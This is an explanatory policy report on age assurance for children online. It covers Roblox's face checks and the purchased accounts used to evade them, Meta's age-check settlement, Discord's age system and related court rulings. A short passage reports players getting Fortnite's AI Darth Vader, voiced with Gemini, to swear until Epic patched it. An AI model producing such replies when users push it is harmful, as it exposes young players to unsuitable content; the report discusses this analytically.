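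The usual remedy for errors in facial age estimation, a buffer above the age threshold, works less well in a chat system because it would move young-looking adults into conversations with children. Roblox would do better to withhold chat from users whose age is in doubt until they provide stronger evidence.

Roblox reports that the models it uses had a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for under-18s in tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation would be about 1.75 years. A child aged 12½ would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing as 18, but someone aged 14½, in the middle of the 13-to-15 band, would be placed outside it 39% of the time. Errors for young adults tend to be larger. With the standard deviation of 3 years used earlier, 12% of people aged 19½ would appear to be under 16 and could chat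 with nine-year-olds.

These rates are illustrative, and Roblox's real rates may be better or worse. Letting users in neighbouring age bands talk makes small mistakes less disruptive, since a 12-year-old placed with 13- to 15-year-olds can still chat with her friends. But it also widens the age gaps that a mistake can allow, since a 16-year-old taken for 15 can talk to nine-year-olds.

### Correcting mistakes, and buying them

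A face check can fail when a parent completes it on a child's account, which puts the child in an adult age band. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) mentions this case and describes two remedies. A parent can correct a child's age once, and users in the adult bands can reset their check once. Users with identity documents have a third option.

Research offers little guidance on how well such remedies work. Ma and colleagues found that only 25 of the 85 publications they reviewed discussed accuracy, error or fairness, and that the literature rarely identifies who is responsible when a check unjustly excludes a child.

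Roblox relies on behaviour to detect adults who want to stay among children. If a user in a child's age band plays over time like a teenager or an adult, Roblox asks for another age check. This should catch some people using borrowed accounts, though they can contact many children before a pattern emerges.

Age-checked accounts soon appeared for sale. The Daily Dot's *Massive identity theft incoming* found an account in the 13-to-15 band on eBay for $19.99 and one in the 18-to-20 band for $2.99. A screenshot on X showed another 13-to-15 account for $5. An adult who bought a 13-to-15 account could chat with players aged 9 to 17 without showing their face. These few listings show that the check could cost very little to evade, but not how many accounts people bought or whether buyers pay more for children's bands.

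Roblox told Ofcom that a VPN does not help users evade its age check, because the same rule applies everywhere. This is an advantage over national laws. Roblox also acknowledged that users can share devices or use someone else's account.

### Half the users, and fewer of them

At the start of February, 45% of Roblox's 144 million daily users had completed an age check. By the end of March, the figure was 51% worldwide and 65% in the United States, according to heise online's *Roblox*. But Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Bets on Safety and Adults Over User Volume* (2026) reports that daily users had fallen to 132 million. The reporting periods don't match exactly, but the drop is too large to ignore. The number of checked users rose only from about 65 million to 67 million, so most of the percentage increase came from having fewer users.

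The figures don't show why the other half had not taken a check. Some may object to a face scan, as many people in the surveys described earlier did, while others may not care about chatting. Roblox has tried to persuade them by showing them signs that conversations are going on around them. The UK Children's Code forbids nudging minors to hand over unnecessary data. Roblox could reply that it needs players' ages to separate chat by age band, but the tactic still works by making children feel left out.

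Among Roblox's age-checked daily users in late January, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17 and 27% were adults. Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes an effort to attract more adults, and reports that the number of daily adult users in the United States had grown 40% in a year. If the effort succeeds, separating adults from children will matter even more.

The age checks appear to have hurt Roblox's growth, although regional restrictions also contributed to the fall from 152 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. MBI Deep Dives' *Roblox 1Q'26* (2026) quotes management as saying that existing players had stayed but the platform was struggling to attract new ones. Managers also admitted that they had not fully understood how less chat would affect the rest of the platform. Players who can't chat are less likely to make friends there, and their silence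 makes games duller for everyone else.

Roblox's revenue still rose 39% from a year earlier, to $1.4 billion. But its shares fell 18% on 1 May after it cut its forecast for 2026 growth in bookings, a measure of what players spend, to between 8% and 12%. Law360's *2 Firms To Lead Roblox Age-Verification Investor Action* reports that a federal judge has since appointed lawyers to lead a proposed class action by investors who allege losses of $48 million. Other companies will probably take note, since the lawsuit is about the cost of a safety measure that regulators had wanted.

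### What Australian testers found

Roblox made nine safety commitments to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, in September 2025. According to Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions*, the commitments included private accounts by default for under-16s and limits on unsolicited contact from adults. eSafety then tested whether Roblox had kept them.

In August 2026, eSafety reported that it had found several gaps earlier in the year:

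- Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent.
- Adults and children could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games.
- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including interests, and the child had no way to hide it.

The face check doesn't block these routes because none of them depends on the chat it controls. An adult could find a child through a forum, learn from her profile that she likes horses, and send her a request. eSafety notes elsewhere that a connections list can hold up to 1,000 people, so one child's visible list could lead to hundreds more.

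Roblox believes it was meeting its obligations, but it gave the regulator a court-enforceable undertaking to close these gaps within three months, by November. Sinha (2026) reports in *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia* that the undertaking lasts three years. An independent auditor must assess the measures, including the age estimation, which is a first under Australia's Online Safety Act. If the auditor publishes error rates for each age band, outsiders could replace illustrations like those above with real figures.

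Roblox told Ofcom in spring 2026 that it was still assessing the overall effect of its age checks. It also argued that neither the Online Safety Act nor Ofcom's code on protecting children specifically requires it to use "highly effective" age assurance.

### Settlements in the United States

American states have used lawsuits and settlements to make some of these measures binding. Roblox agreed in April 2026 to pay three states $35.8 million, and five other states still had cases open, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Settles With States for $35.8 Million Over Child Safety* (2026). One of the agreements, with Nevada, requires age checks for all users and monitoring for people whose age the system got wrong, according to Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Legal Agreement with Roblox*. South Dakota announced its own $15 million settlement in July, in South Dakota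 Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Announces $15 Million Settlement With Interactive Gaming Platform Roblox* (2026).

Kansas settled with Roblox in September. KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M* reports that the company will pay the state $9.8 million over three years and fund a $500,000 awareness campaign. It must also group users by age for chat, strengthen parents' controls and limit transfers of Robux, the platform's currency, which strangers could otherwise give as gifts. Breaking the agreement would cost Roblox another $10 million.

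These settlements total about $61 million, or roughly four days of Roblox's revenue in early 2026. The terms probably matter more than the money, because Roblox can't drop the checks in those states even if growth stays weak.

### AI that reads every message

Roblox's most widespread use of AI for safety is chat moderation, which players rarely notice. Automated systems check text and voice chat for signs of grooming, block personal information and rephrase messages that contain profanity. Roblox doesn't encrypt messages, so its systems can scan them all. Its agreement with Nevada requires it to leave messages involving minors unencrypted.

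Grooming is hard to detect because most of the messages are innocent on their own. One 10-year-old might ask another, "Do you have a brother?", but the same question is a warning sign after a week of compliments and questions about when the child's parents are out. A filter therefore needs to analyze whole conversations.

Automated grooming detection will also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 in every million conversations involve grooming, and a filter detects nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers would receive about 1,000 innocent conversations along with the nine real cases. That may be worthwhile, but automatically banning users at that point would penalize people in about 110 innocent conversations for each one that involved grooming. Roblox removed technical details of its detection from the public version of its letter to Ofcom, so outsiders can't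 tell what its actual error rates are. Withholding the details makes some sense because predators could use them, but publishing overall error rates would reveal little.

The filter that blocks personal information doesn't apply in the same way between trusted friends. An adult who becomes a trusted friend gets past both the age bands and this filter.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that could talk aloud with players. Google's Gemini model generated the character's replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in a recreation of the late James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's permission. Within hours, players had recorded the character swearing, and Epic quickly changed the system to stop it.

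A rating body can read or hear every line a scripted character will say before release, but Darth Vader's lines in *Fortnite* depended partly on what each player said to him. In one widely shared clip, he repeated a player's swear word while telling her off for using it. *Fortnite* already had a rating suitable for young teenagers, and it didn't have to be rated again before the character was added or his behavior was fixed.

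More testing would help, but it can miss rare unsuitable replies. If one reply in 10,000 is unsuitable, a tester who tries 1,000 lines has a 90% chance of finding none. But a million players who hear ten replies each will get about 1,000 unsuitable ones. So the company needs to check replies as the model produces them and be able to turn the character off quickly.

An age check can let a platform turn off such a character for younger players or give them a version with tighter limits. A generous buffer is much safer for AI characters than for human chat, because an adult whom the software takes for 12 only gets a more restricted character, which puts no child at risk. A platform that uses one face check for both chat and AI characters should therefore respond to a doubtful result by blocking chat with strangers but allowing the children's version of the character.

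Companies may also have a legal reason to keep characters on topic. California's SB 243 has an exemption for game characters, but a Vader character that talks about a player's divorced parents might not qualify for it.

### Objects nobody has rated

AI tools that generate objects raise the same problem as those that generate speech. Roblox's Cube model, released in 2025, turns a typed description into a 3D object. Roblox's existing moderation scans uploaded material with AI and evaluates scenes during play for possible violations. Evaluating scenes matters more for objects that players generate inside a running game, because the developer never had a finished object to submit.

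Roblox bans free-form drawing games for under-16s. The company doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that players can draw anything, whatever label the game has. A game that lets players generate objects from text is at least as unpredictable, so the ban is a useful precedent. A platform could allow such a game for children if software checked each object before other players saw it, or if players could only combine approved parts.

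Ofcom has told platforms that they should not test new AI tools on children. Roblox replied that it assesses AI risks before significant launches and would try to notify the regulator, although the law doesn't require notice. It withheld the details of its process as commercially sensitive.

### Age ratings for games that keep changing

Roblox planned to start replacing its own maturity labels in late 2026 with ratings from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). A developer answers a questionnaire, and software converts the answers into local ratings, such as ESRB in the United States and PEGI in much of Europe. This is practical for a platform with millions of games, and parents already know the labels. But the ratings depend on the developer's answers, and a developer whose game includes a talking AI character has to predict what it will say.

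Rating bodies have long had a similar difficulty with players' conversations. ESRB uses a separate notice, "Users Interact", which warns parents about contact with other people but doesn't change the age rating. PEGI introduced criteria in 2026 under which a game's communication features can raise its age label.

A comparable notice for AI could let parents know that a game generates speech or objects during play, and whether they can switch this off. The notice would be more useful if developers also had to report major changes, such as a new language model or the addition of memory to a character, since parents can learn little about either from last year's rating. The ICO could check some of this in practice by extending its review of ten mobile games to AI features.

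## What must social platforms now do to find and protect minors?

A US court judgment requires Meta to assess the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in 47 states by about the end of August 2027. The judgment limits the share of minors Meta may mistake for adults but sets no limit on the reverse error. Teenagers whom Meta identifies will get two hours a day on the two apps and almost no access at night, unless a parent loosens the rules. The judgment binds only Meta. Discord chose its own methods for the system it introduced in September 2026 and announced no error rates.

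### A settlement in the second week of trial

The states accused Meta of building features into Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the two sides settled in August 2026, during the second week of a trial involving four of the states. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on 26 August, according to PPC Land (2026). The judgment makes the settlement a court order, so the states can go back to court if Meta breaks it.

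Meta will pay the settling states up to $17.2 billion over ten years but admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the settlement. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join, though ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta announced a separate agreement with Texas the same day.

### How Meta must check ages

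EFF (2026) reproduces much of section II.A, the age assurance section of Meta's agreement with the settling states. Within a year, Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to each user in those states. It can license a commercial method, such as facial age estimation, or use its own, such as a model that infers age from behaviour. It must also consider age signals from Apple and Google. Users Meta classes as under 13 lose their accounts, and those classed as 13 to 17 get teen accounts.

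A third party must test each method every year. Meta must also limit how many times a user can attempt a check, which some Australian platforms failed to do. If an account that passed as an adult's later looks like a teenager's, and Meta concludes that the owner probably evaded the check, it must ask for another check. The user can refuse and accept a teen account instead. Meta must give anyone who claims to have been mistaken for a minor an easily visible way to appeal and a timely decision with reasons.

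If Meta has not assessed a new user after 14 days, the user gets a teen account, unless they state an age of 18 or over, in which case they get a separate set of protections. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 would therefore stay off a teen account until one of Meta's methods identified her as a minor. The exception appears in the text EFF quotes, although EFF reads the clause as putting every unassessed new user on a teen account.

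The deletion rules have gaps too. Meta and its vendors may hold age-check data only as long as they need it to determine the user's age. They must then immediately queue it for deletion and delete it within "a reasonable period of time", which the agreement does not define. Meta can keep metadata about which method a user chose for as long as it needs that metadata to detect evasion, and then has 90 days to delete it.

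The rule covers data that Meta itself collects from users aged 13 or over only if Meta collects it solely to check age. It therefore seems not to cover likes, friend lists and viewing histories, which Meta's models can use as evidence of age.

#### A model to find children under 13

Meta must also build a model that detects children under 13. When the model finds one, Meta must check whether the child's friends are also under 13. This is sensible because most ten-year-olds have friends of about the same age.

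Meta may keep data from children it has already found and use it to develop and test the model. The data provides correctly labelled examples of children who lied about their ages. Meta can't use it for advertising, marketing or feed ranking.

Keeping children's data without a parent's consent could break COPPA. According to ComplexDiscovery, the attorneys general gave up specified claims over the data Meta needs to build the model, and Meta's commitment to build it depends on that waiver. The FTC, which was not a party to the deal, has promised not to enforce COPPA over age-check data only if the data is deleted promptly, so its promise may not cover records that Meta keeps for training.

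### How many minors Meta may miss

eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* found that Meta had disclosed no error rates for its AI age checks. The judgment now sets maximum missed-minor rates. The last column of this table applies them to an invented group of 600,000 users aged 13 to 15 and 400,000 aged 16 to 17:

| Method | Must meet the limit within | Limit, ages 13 to 15 | Limit, ages 16 to 17 | Minors treated as adults |
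|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | One year | 3% | 10% | 58,000 |
| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% | 98,000 |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% | 70,000 |

For commercial methods, the total is 58,000 missed minors, made up of 18,000 younger teenagers (3% of 600,000) and 40,000 older ones (10% of 400,000). Meta's first-year limits allow 42,000 younger and 56,000 older teenagers to be missed, or 98,000 in total. That is 9.8% of the whole group, somewhat lower than the 12% missed-minor rate reported for ChatGPT's age prediction, although the two groups may have different mixes of ages.

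Meta can't get the looser limits by copying a commercial product, because its own method counts as commercial if it uses the same or functionally identical technology. In practice, the looser limits will mostly benefit Meta's behavioural models.

None of the limits count minors who get past the check by cheating. Suppose 100,000 of the million minors in the example do so, for instance by showing it an older sister's face. If the check then misses 5.8% of the other 900,000, about 152,000 minors end up with adult accounts while Meta still meets the commercial limits.

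The limits also appear to apply to each method separately, and using two methods can raise the combined error. Suppose Meta's own model misses 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and all those it catches appeal through a commercial face check that misses 10%. The second check would pass another 8.6% of the original group, for a total of nearly 23%. Many teenagers would not appeal, so the real figure should be lower, but Meta could comply with both limits and still miss more teenagers than either limit allows.

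Each limit also applies to a whole age band, so it can hide weak results at a particular age. If a band contains equal numbers of 16- and 17-year-olds, a method could miss 4% of the younger group and 16% of the older and still meet the 10% limit. The limit could hide a gap between girls and boys in the same way.

### Adults on teen accounts

Meta can meet these limits by raising its cut-off, but that puts more adults on teen accounts. In the earlier illustration of facial age estimation, a cut-off of 21 kept the share of 17-year-olds missed within the judgment's 10% limit but refused three-quarters of 19-year-olds.

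The judgment doesn't cap this second kind of error. Suppose the million minors share the platform with 9 million adults, and Meta's checks just meet the commercial limits. They correctly identify 942,000 minors. If they also misjudge 5% of the adults, 450,000 adults join them on teen accounts, and about 32% of the people whom Meta classes as minors are adults:

| Adults misjudged | Adults on teen accounts | Share of teen accounts held by adults |
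|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 450,000 | 32% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 49% |

This rule restricts an adult on a teen account more than most safer defaults do. For example, a nurse who finishes work at midnight could send messages but couldn't look at Instagram until 6 a.m. A parent can relax the rule for a teenager, but an adult has to win an appeal, possibly by providing an ID.

Meta has a commercial reason to avoid this error, because it can't show adverts to people it has locked out. It also earns more from a 17-year-old it fails to identify as a minor than from one with a two-hour limit. Both incentives favour a lower cut-off, so Meta will probably aim to meet the limits on missed minors without going much below them.

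### What changes for teenagers

By default, a teen account in the settling states will have these restrictions:

- Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, not counting most videos and audio of at least 22 minutes.
- No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages.
- No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between mid-August and mid-June.
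- A pause after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, plus a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
- No count of likes on the teenager's own posts.

Teen accounts also can't use filters that reshape a face in ways that would otherwise take cosmetic surgery. They can still use filters that add elf ears or ordinary make-up.

Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow. Meta has four months, until about the end of December 2026, to offer it. The personalised feed remains the default, whereas New York and California require a parent's consent for a personalised feed. Because teenagers have to switch the new feed on, it will probably affect far fewer of them than the two-hour limit will.

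A teenager can't relax the time limits alone, but a parent who links an account to the teenager's can. The parent then sees how long the teenager spends on the apps, whom they are connected to and who messages them. The parent also gets a daily notice of any adult the teenager has communicated with directly for the first time. EFF points out that a teenager must give up a lot of privacy to get looser limits, which is a particular problem for those who don't have a safe relationship with their parents.

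Meta has no reliable way to confirm that the supervising adult is a parent, a problem it shares with other forms of parental consent. An older friend could therefore lift a 14-year-old's daily limit. According to AFP's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026), the whole deal depends on age and parent checks that nobody has yet made work.

### Too strict or too weak?

The states present the deal as a quick way to change two of the largest social platforms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) stresses that Meta must make the changes "within months". Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that the settlement was not perfect but included many protections her organisation had been fighting for, such as time limits and "robust age assurance". PBS quotes an outside assessment that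 calls the age-check terms "reasonably good", partly because they include measurement.

Measurement is the strongest part of the states' case. Outsiders could not test many of the claims platforms have made about age checks. Meta will have numerical targets, and an independent auditor will have access to its raw data, internal documents and staff.

EFF thinks the deal is bad for everyone who uses the platforms. It objects that adults must submit to an age assessment and get no new privacy protections or controls in return. It also argues that the states should have made Meta collect less data, but instead they required more monitoring for ten years. For example, Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find teenagers' second accounts, and must look for suspicious accounts in teenagers' message threads. Nothing in the deal stops the attorneys general from seeking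 the resulting data for other investigations.

Some of this monitoring is hard to avoid. A two-hour limit does little if a teenager can get two more hours by opening a second account, and an auditor can't measure errors without data. Meta was already matching accounts this way, but a company can normally stop such tracking if it wants to, and Meta now can't until the agreement ends. EFF's complaint about adults is harder to answer, because the states could have capped both error rates.

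New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has the opposite objection. His state had already won a jury verdict against Meta and a court order that included limits on the company's chatbots. Torrez, who had hoped for more from a nationwide deal, told Gioino that the national settlement doesn't go as far. New Mexico got stronger terms by going to trial, but 47 states might not have. Jackson reports that some observers doubt that a law or a court order could have imposed the settlement's terms.

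#### Five billion dollars for changing other platforms

Meta (2026) argues that the protections will work fully only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same ones. Meta benefits if its competitors have to limit teenagers' time too, but the argument is right about time limits, because a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead of reducing her total screen time.

The deal gives the states a financial reason to pursue those competitors. By EFF's account, Meta's payments include more than $11 billion over ten years, and the states get another $5 billion if Meta's main competitors for teenagers adopt similar measures. A state forfeits its share of the extra money if it doesn't meet the condition within those ten years. EFF expects the deal to encourage lawsuits and regulation against YouTube, TikTok and Snap. States might have brought such cases anyway, but the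 prospect of payment from Meta could make it harder for them to judge whether the changes at other companies are worthwhile.

### Discord's system

In February 2026, Discord announced a global system to estimate users' ages automatically, though no nationwide judgment required it to. According to EFF, users the system didn't identify as adults would have to scan their faces or upload a government ID to avoid the teen settings. Many users objected. A few months earlier, a breach had exposed ID photographs from Discord's support system. Discord admitted mistakes and postponed the rollout, but still introduced checks in Brazil and Texas because of new laws.

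The revised system began on 22 September. According to Discord, it sorts accounts using signals such as how long an account has existed and what kinds of servers (Discord's community spaces) the user has joined. It doesn't examine messages or calls. Each account falls into one of three groups:

- **Adult.** Nothing changes.
- **Teen (13 to 17).** The user can still message friends, join voice calls and take part in most servers, but can't open age-restricted content or spaces or change certain settings.
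- **Unconfirmed.** Discord doesn't have enough evidence, as with most new accounts, and withholds some adult content and settings.

A low score doesn't trigger a compulsory check. Users in the teen and unconfirmed groups need to confirm their age only if they want the features that Discord reserves for adults.

Like the February plan, the new one starts with an automatic estimate. The main difference is that users now have more ways to prove their age. Depending on their region and device, they can use a credit card or share an age range from Apple or Google. Stripe, a payment company, checks the card and keeps its last four digits. Neither Discord nor its age-check vendor, k-ID, sees the card details. Discord also offers AgeKey, a proof of age that people set up once and can reuse on other services.

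Some of the new options protect privacy better but provide weaker evidence of age. A phone's age range may be based on a false birth date, and a teenager could borrow a parent's card. An ID scan with a matching selfie is harder to fake, but it is the method users disliked.

#### What the 90% figure means

Discord promises that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age. That figure reflects how convenient the system is for users but doesn't measure its accuracy. If the system wrongly puts a 15-year-old in the adult group, it won't ask her for proof either, so she counts towards the 90%.

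Relying on account age could lead to such a mistake. Discord's minimum age is 13, so someone who has had an account for five years should be at least 18. But a child who joined at 10 with a false birth date would be only 15. Discord says it combines several signals and that no single server determines the result, which should reduce such errors, though by an unknown amount.

Discord also describes its accuracy as "matching what's possible with biometrics". The face algorithms in NIST's tests differed greatly in accuracy, so that description covers a very wide range.

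| | Meta under the judgment | Discord since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence of age | A commercial method or Meta's own | Account signals, not messages |
| New user with no result | Teen account after 14 days, with an exception for stated adults | Some adult features withheld until there is enough evidence |
| Limit on missed minors | 3% to 14%, by method, age and year | None announced |
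| Main restrictions on teens | Time, night access, notifications and content | Age-restricted content, spaces and settings |

Discord treats new accounts more cautiously in one respect. The 15-year-old who claims to be 19 starts without access to some adult features there, whereas on Instagram her stated age exempts her from a teen account until Meta assesses her. But the restrictions she avoids on Instagram are much tighter than those she faces on Discord.

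### Florida's lawsuit against Discord

Florida sued Discord on 15 October, about three weeks after the new system began. Attorney General James Uthmeier claims that the platform does too little to protect minors from sexual predators (WLRN, *Florida AG Uthmeier files suit against Discord*, 2026). The suit alleges negligence, deceptive practices and a public nuisance over Discord's child safety claims and age verification (McConvey, *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

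The case grew out of an investigation that Florida opened in March. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Discord over Child Safety Concerns* cites reports that predators first contact minors in games such as Roblox and *Fortnite*, then persuade them to continue on Discord. If those reports are accurate, Roblox's separation of players by age protects a child only while the conversation stays on Roblox.

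Nevada, Indiana and New Jersey sued Discord before Texas did in May (Texas Tribune, 2026). *Attorney General Ford Sues Online Platform Discord* (Nevada Attorney General, 2026) alleges a lack of age verification, weak moderation and account bans, and a refusal to limit contact between children and adult strangers.

Discord's September system mainly addresses the first complaint. It estimates who is a minor and blocks minors from adult spaces. But an adult and a 14-year-old can both belong to an ordinary server about a game without breaking an age rule. To reduce the risk of adults reaching children this way, Discord would have to use its age groups to restrict who can contact whom, as Roblox does. If it then mistook an adult for a teenager, that adult could gain easier access to children.

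## Do these laws conflict with free expression and children's rights?

Some of these laws probably conflict with free expression in the United States. Courts have let California restrict personalised feeds and Texas require age checks in app stores while lawsuits continue. But they have blocked the parts of California's design code that were vague or required companies to judge content. The Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornography sites but hasn't decided whether states can require them for social platforms, games or chatbots. International children's rights law supports requiring age-appropriate design, but it also counts against excluding all minors from a service or letting parents monitor everything they do.

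### How US courts test a law on speech

The First Amendment limits governments, not companies, so a platform can close a teenager's account for almost any reason, but a state that orders it to do so may have to justify the order in court. Minors also have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that games are protected speech, like books.

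A court first asks whether a law restricts speech at all, and then whether it targets speech because of its content. A ban on notifications after midnight applies whatever they say, so it is content-neutral. A ban on showing minors videos about dieting is content-based. The answers determine how strictly the court reviews the law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes three levels:

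| Level of review | When it applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | It restricts no protected speech | Have some conceivable reason behind it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It is content-neutral, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | Serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | It targets protected speech because of its content | Be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest |

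The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. The Supreme Court says it has only once held that a law passed strict scrutiny under the First Amendment.

Laws meant for minors can also burden adults by removing material they have a right to see or by making them prove their age to see it. Some adults will go without the material to avoid the age check.

### What *Paxton* decided

Texas requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Representatives of the pornography industry sued, and the Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Its reasoning had four steps:

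1. Some sexual material is obscene for minors but not for adults. Minors have no constitutional right to it, so states may keep them from it.
2. The power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it. Asking for proof of age is ordinary, as with alcohol, tattoos and handgun licences.
3. Adults have a right to the material but no right to avoid an age check. The burden on them is therefore incidental, and intermediate scrutiny applies.
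4. The law passes because shielding children from sexual material is an important interest, and Texas didn't have to choose the least restrictive method.

Justice Elena Kagan rejected the third step in her dissent. She argued that a law directly burdens adults when it singles out speech by its content and makes that speech harder for them to see, so strict scrutiny should apply. She thought the Texas law might pass even that test, but only if Texas had no way to protect minors that interfered less with adults.

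The decision doesn't settle the matter for general platforms because the first step in its reasoning doesn't hold there. Makeup videos, news and most conversations in games aren't obscene for anyone, so a 15-year-old has her own right to them. The majority also accepted in a footnote that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same level of scrutiny as a ban.

A chatbot that writes pornography is closer to the Texas case. But whether the Texas law applies depends on what share of a site's material is sexual, and a chatbot has no fixed stock of material to measure.

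Intermediate scrutiny still limits how a state can check age. Texas conceded that it couldn't require a sworn statement from an adult's biological parent, and the Court gave this as an example of a requirement that would fail intermediate scrutiny. The Court didn't decide whether the Texas law allows face scans.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a stricter test in 2004 to a federal law with a similar aim. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from the US free speech group FIRE, objects that the decision relies on a new category of "partially protected" speech.

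### California's design code

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the code took effect. It brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a law for everyone. Since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a facial challenger must identify everything the law covers and show that a substantial share of its applications are unconstitutional. If a code covered 1,000 services and violated the rights of 50 social platforms, a facial challenge would probably fail, although courts don't literally count services. Any of the 50 could still sue for itself.

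This rule decided much of the appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, faulted NetChoice for focusing on companies that publish content, when the code might also apply to ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps.

| Provision | Ninth Circuit's view | Position after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Probably unconstitutional, because companies must judge content (2024 ruling) | Blocked |
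| Estimate ages, or protect everyone | NetChoice hasn't shown that it violates free speech | Unblocked, and back before the lower court |
| Limits on profiling and other uses of data | Probably too vague | Blocked |
| Ban on manipulative design ("dark patterns") | Probably too vague | Blocked |
| High-privacy defaults, clear notices, privacy tools | No sufficient reason yet to block them | Unblocked |

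The court found that the age estimation rule doesn't restrict content on its face, and that a company can avoid it by giving everyone the minors' protections. *Paxton*, by contrast, concerned a check that people must pass before they can see anything. Under the age estimation rule, companies must match the certainty of their estimates to the risks of their "data management practices". The ruling leaves open whether that phrase covers harmful content, as it did for the impact assessments. If it does, the rule may still face First Amendment review.

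The vagueness ruling could have wider effects. The code barred using data in ways "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing. Helping an abuser find a child clearly qualifies, but the court couldn't tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings do. A company with millions of young users might therefore be liable for one child's reaction.

The state also relied on "best interests", the first standard of the UK code. Family courts use that test, but a judge in a custody case has detailed facts about one child, while a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. The ICO's code explains the term at length, but the California law does not define it.

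The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, thinks this is easy to fix. Its *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could delete the vague words and keep the limits, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use those words. This seems too optimistic about Vermont, whose code requires companies to avoid causing foreseeable emotional distress, which a judge may find as hard to define as "hurt feelings".

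Both sides claimed success. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked, while *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (McGinn, 2026) describes many of the code's other provisions as enforceable. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned that the state might again agree to suspend enforcement if NetChoice renewed its challenge.

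### Personalised feeds

California's feed law, SB 976, has done better in court. NetChoice first challenged it on behalf of its members, but the Ninth Circuit (2025) ruled that it couldn't do so without more information and the participation of individual companies. The court sided with NetChoice on one provision, a default setting that hid like counts on posts. Meta has since agreed, in its settlement with the states, to hide like counts on teenagers' own posts. A settlement can therefore include a rule that a state may be unable to impose by law.

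Meta, TikTok and Google then sued in their own names. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules. He likened a feed that predicts what will keep a user engaged to "a mirror that reflects back to users" what they already do, according to Swift (2026), in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*. In his view, such a feed expresses no opinion about what is interesting. Later that month he also refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, which was still pending in October.

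In *Moody*, the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Real feeds apply the platform's standards and also respond to behaviour. A company that gives a comment five times the weight of a completed view has made a choice, but it is hard to say what message the company conveys by it.

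Even if a feed isn't the company's speech, the posts in it are other people's speech. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues for EFF that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts from other users. This objection is stronger than the companies' claim that the feed is their own speech. The state can reply that teenagers can still find every post by searching for it or following its author, but they can't search for communities they don't know about.

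A newer California law, AB 1709, restricts personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and the same three companies sued in November. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) summarises their claim that the law is an attack on editorial discretion and parental choice. The complaint about parental choice is new, because SB 976 lets parents allow a personalised feed.

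### App stores and account bans

The Texas app store act, SB 2420, requires age checks and a parent's consent for minors' downloads. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the act in December 2025, according to Goldman's *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*. The federal appeals court for Texas suspended that injunction, at first without giving reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026) reports that the appeals court ruled on 4 June 2026 that Texas would probably win.

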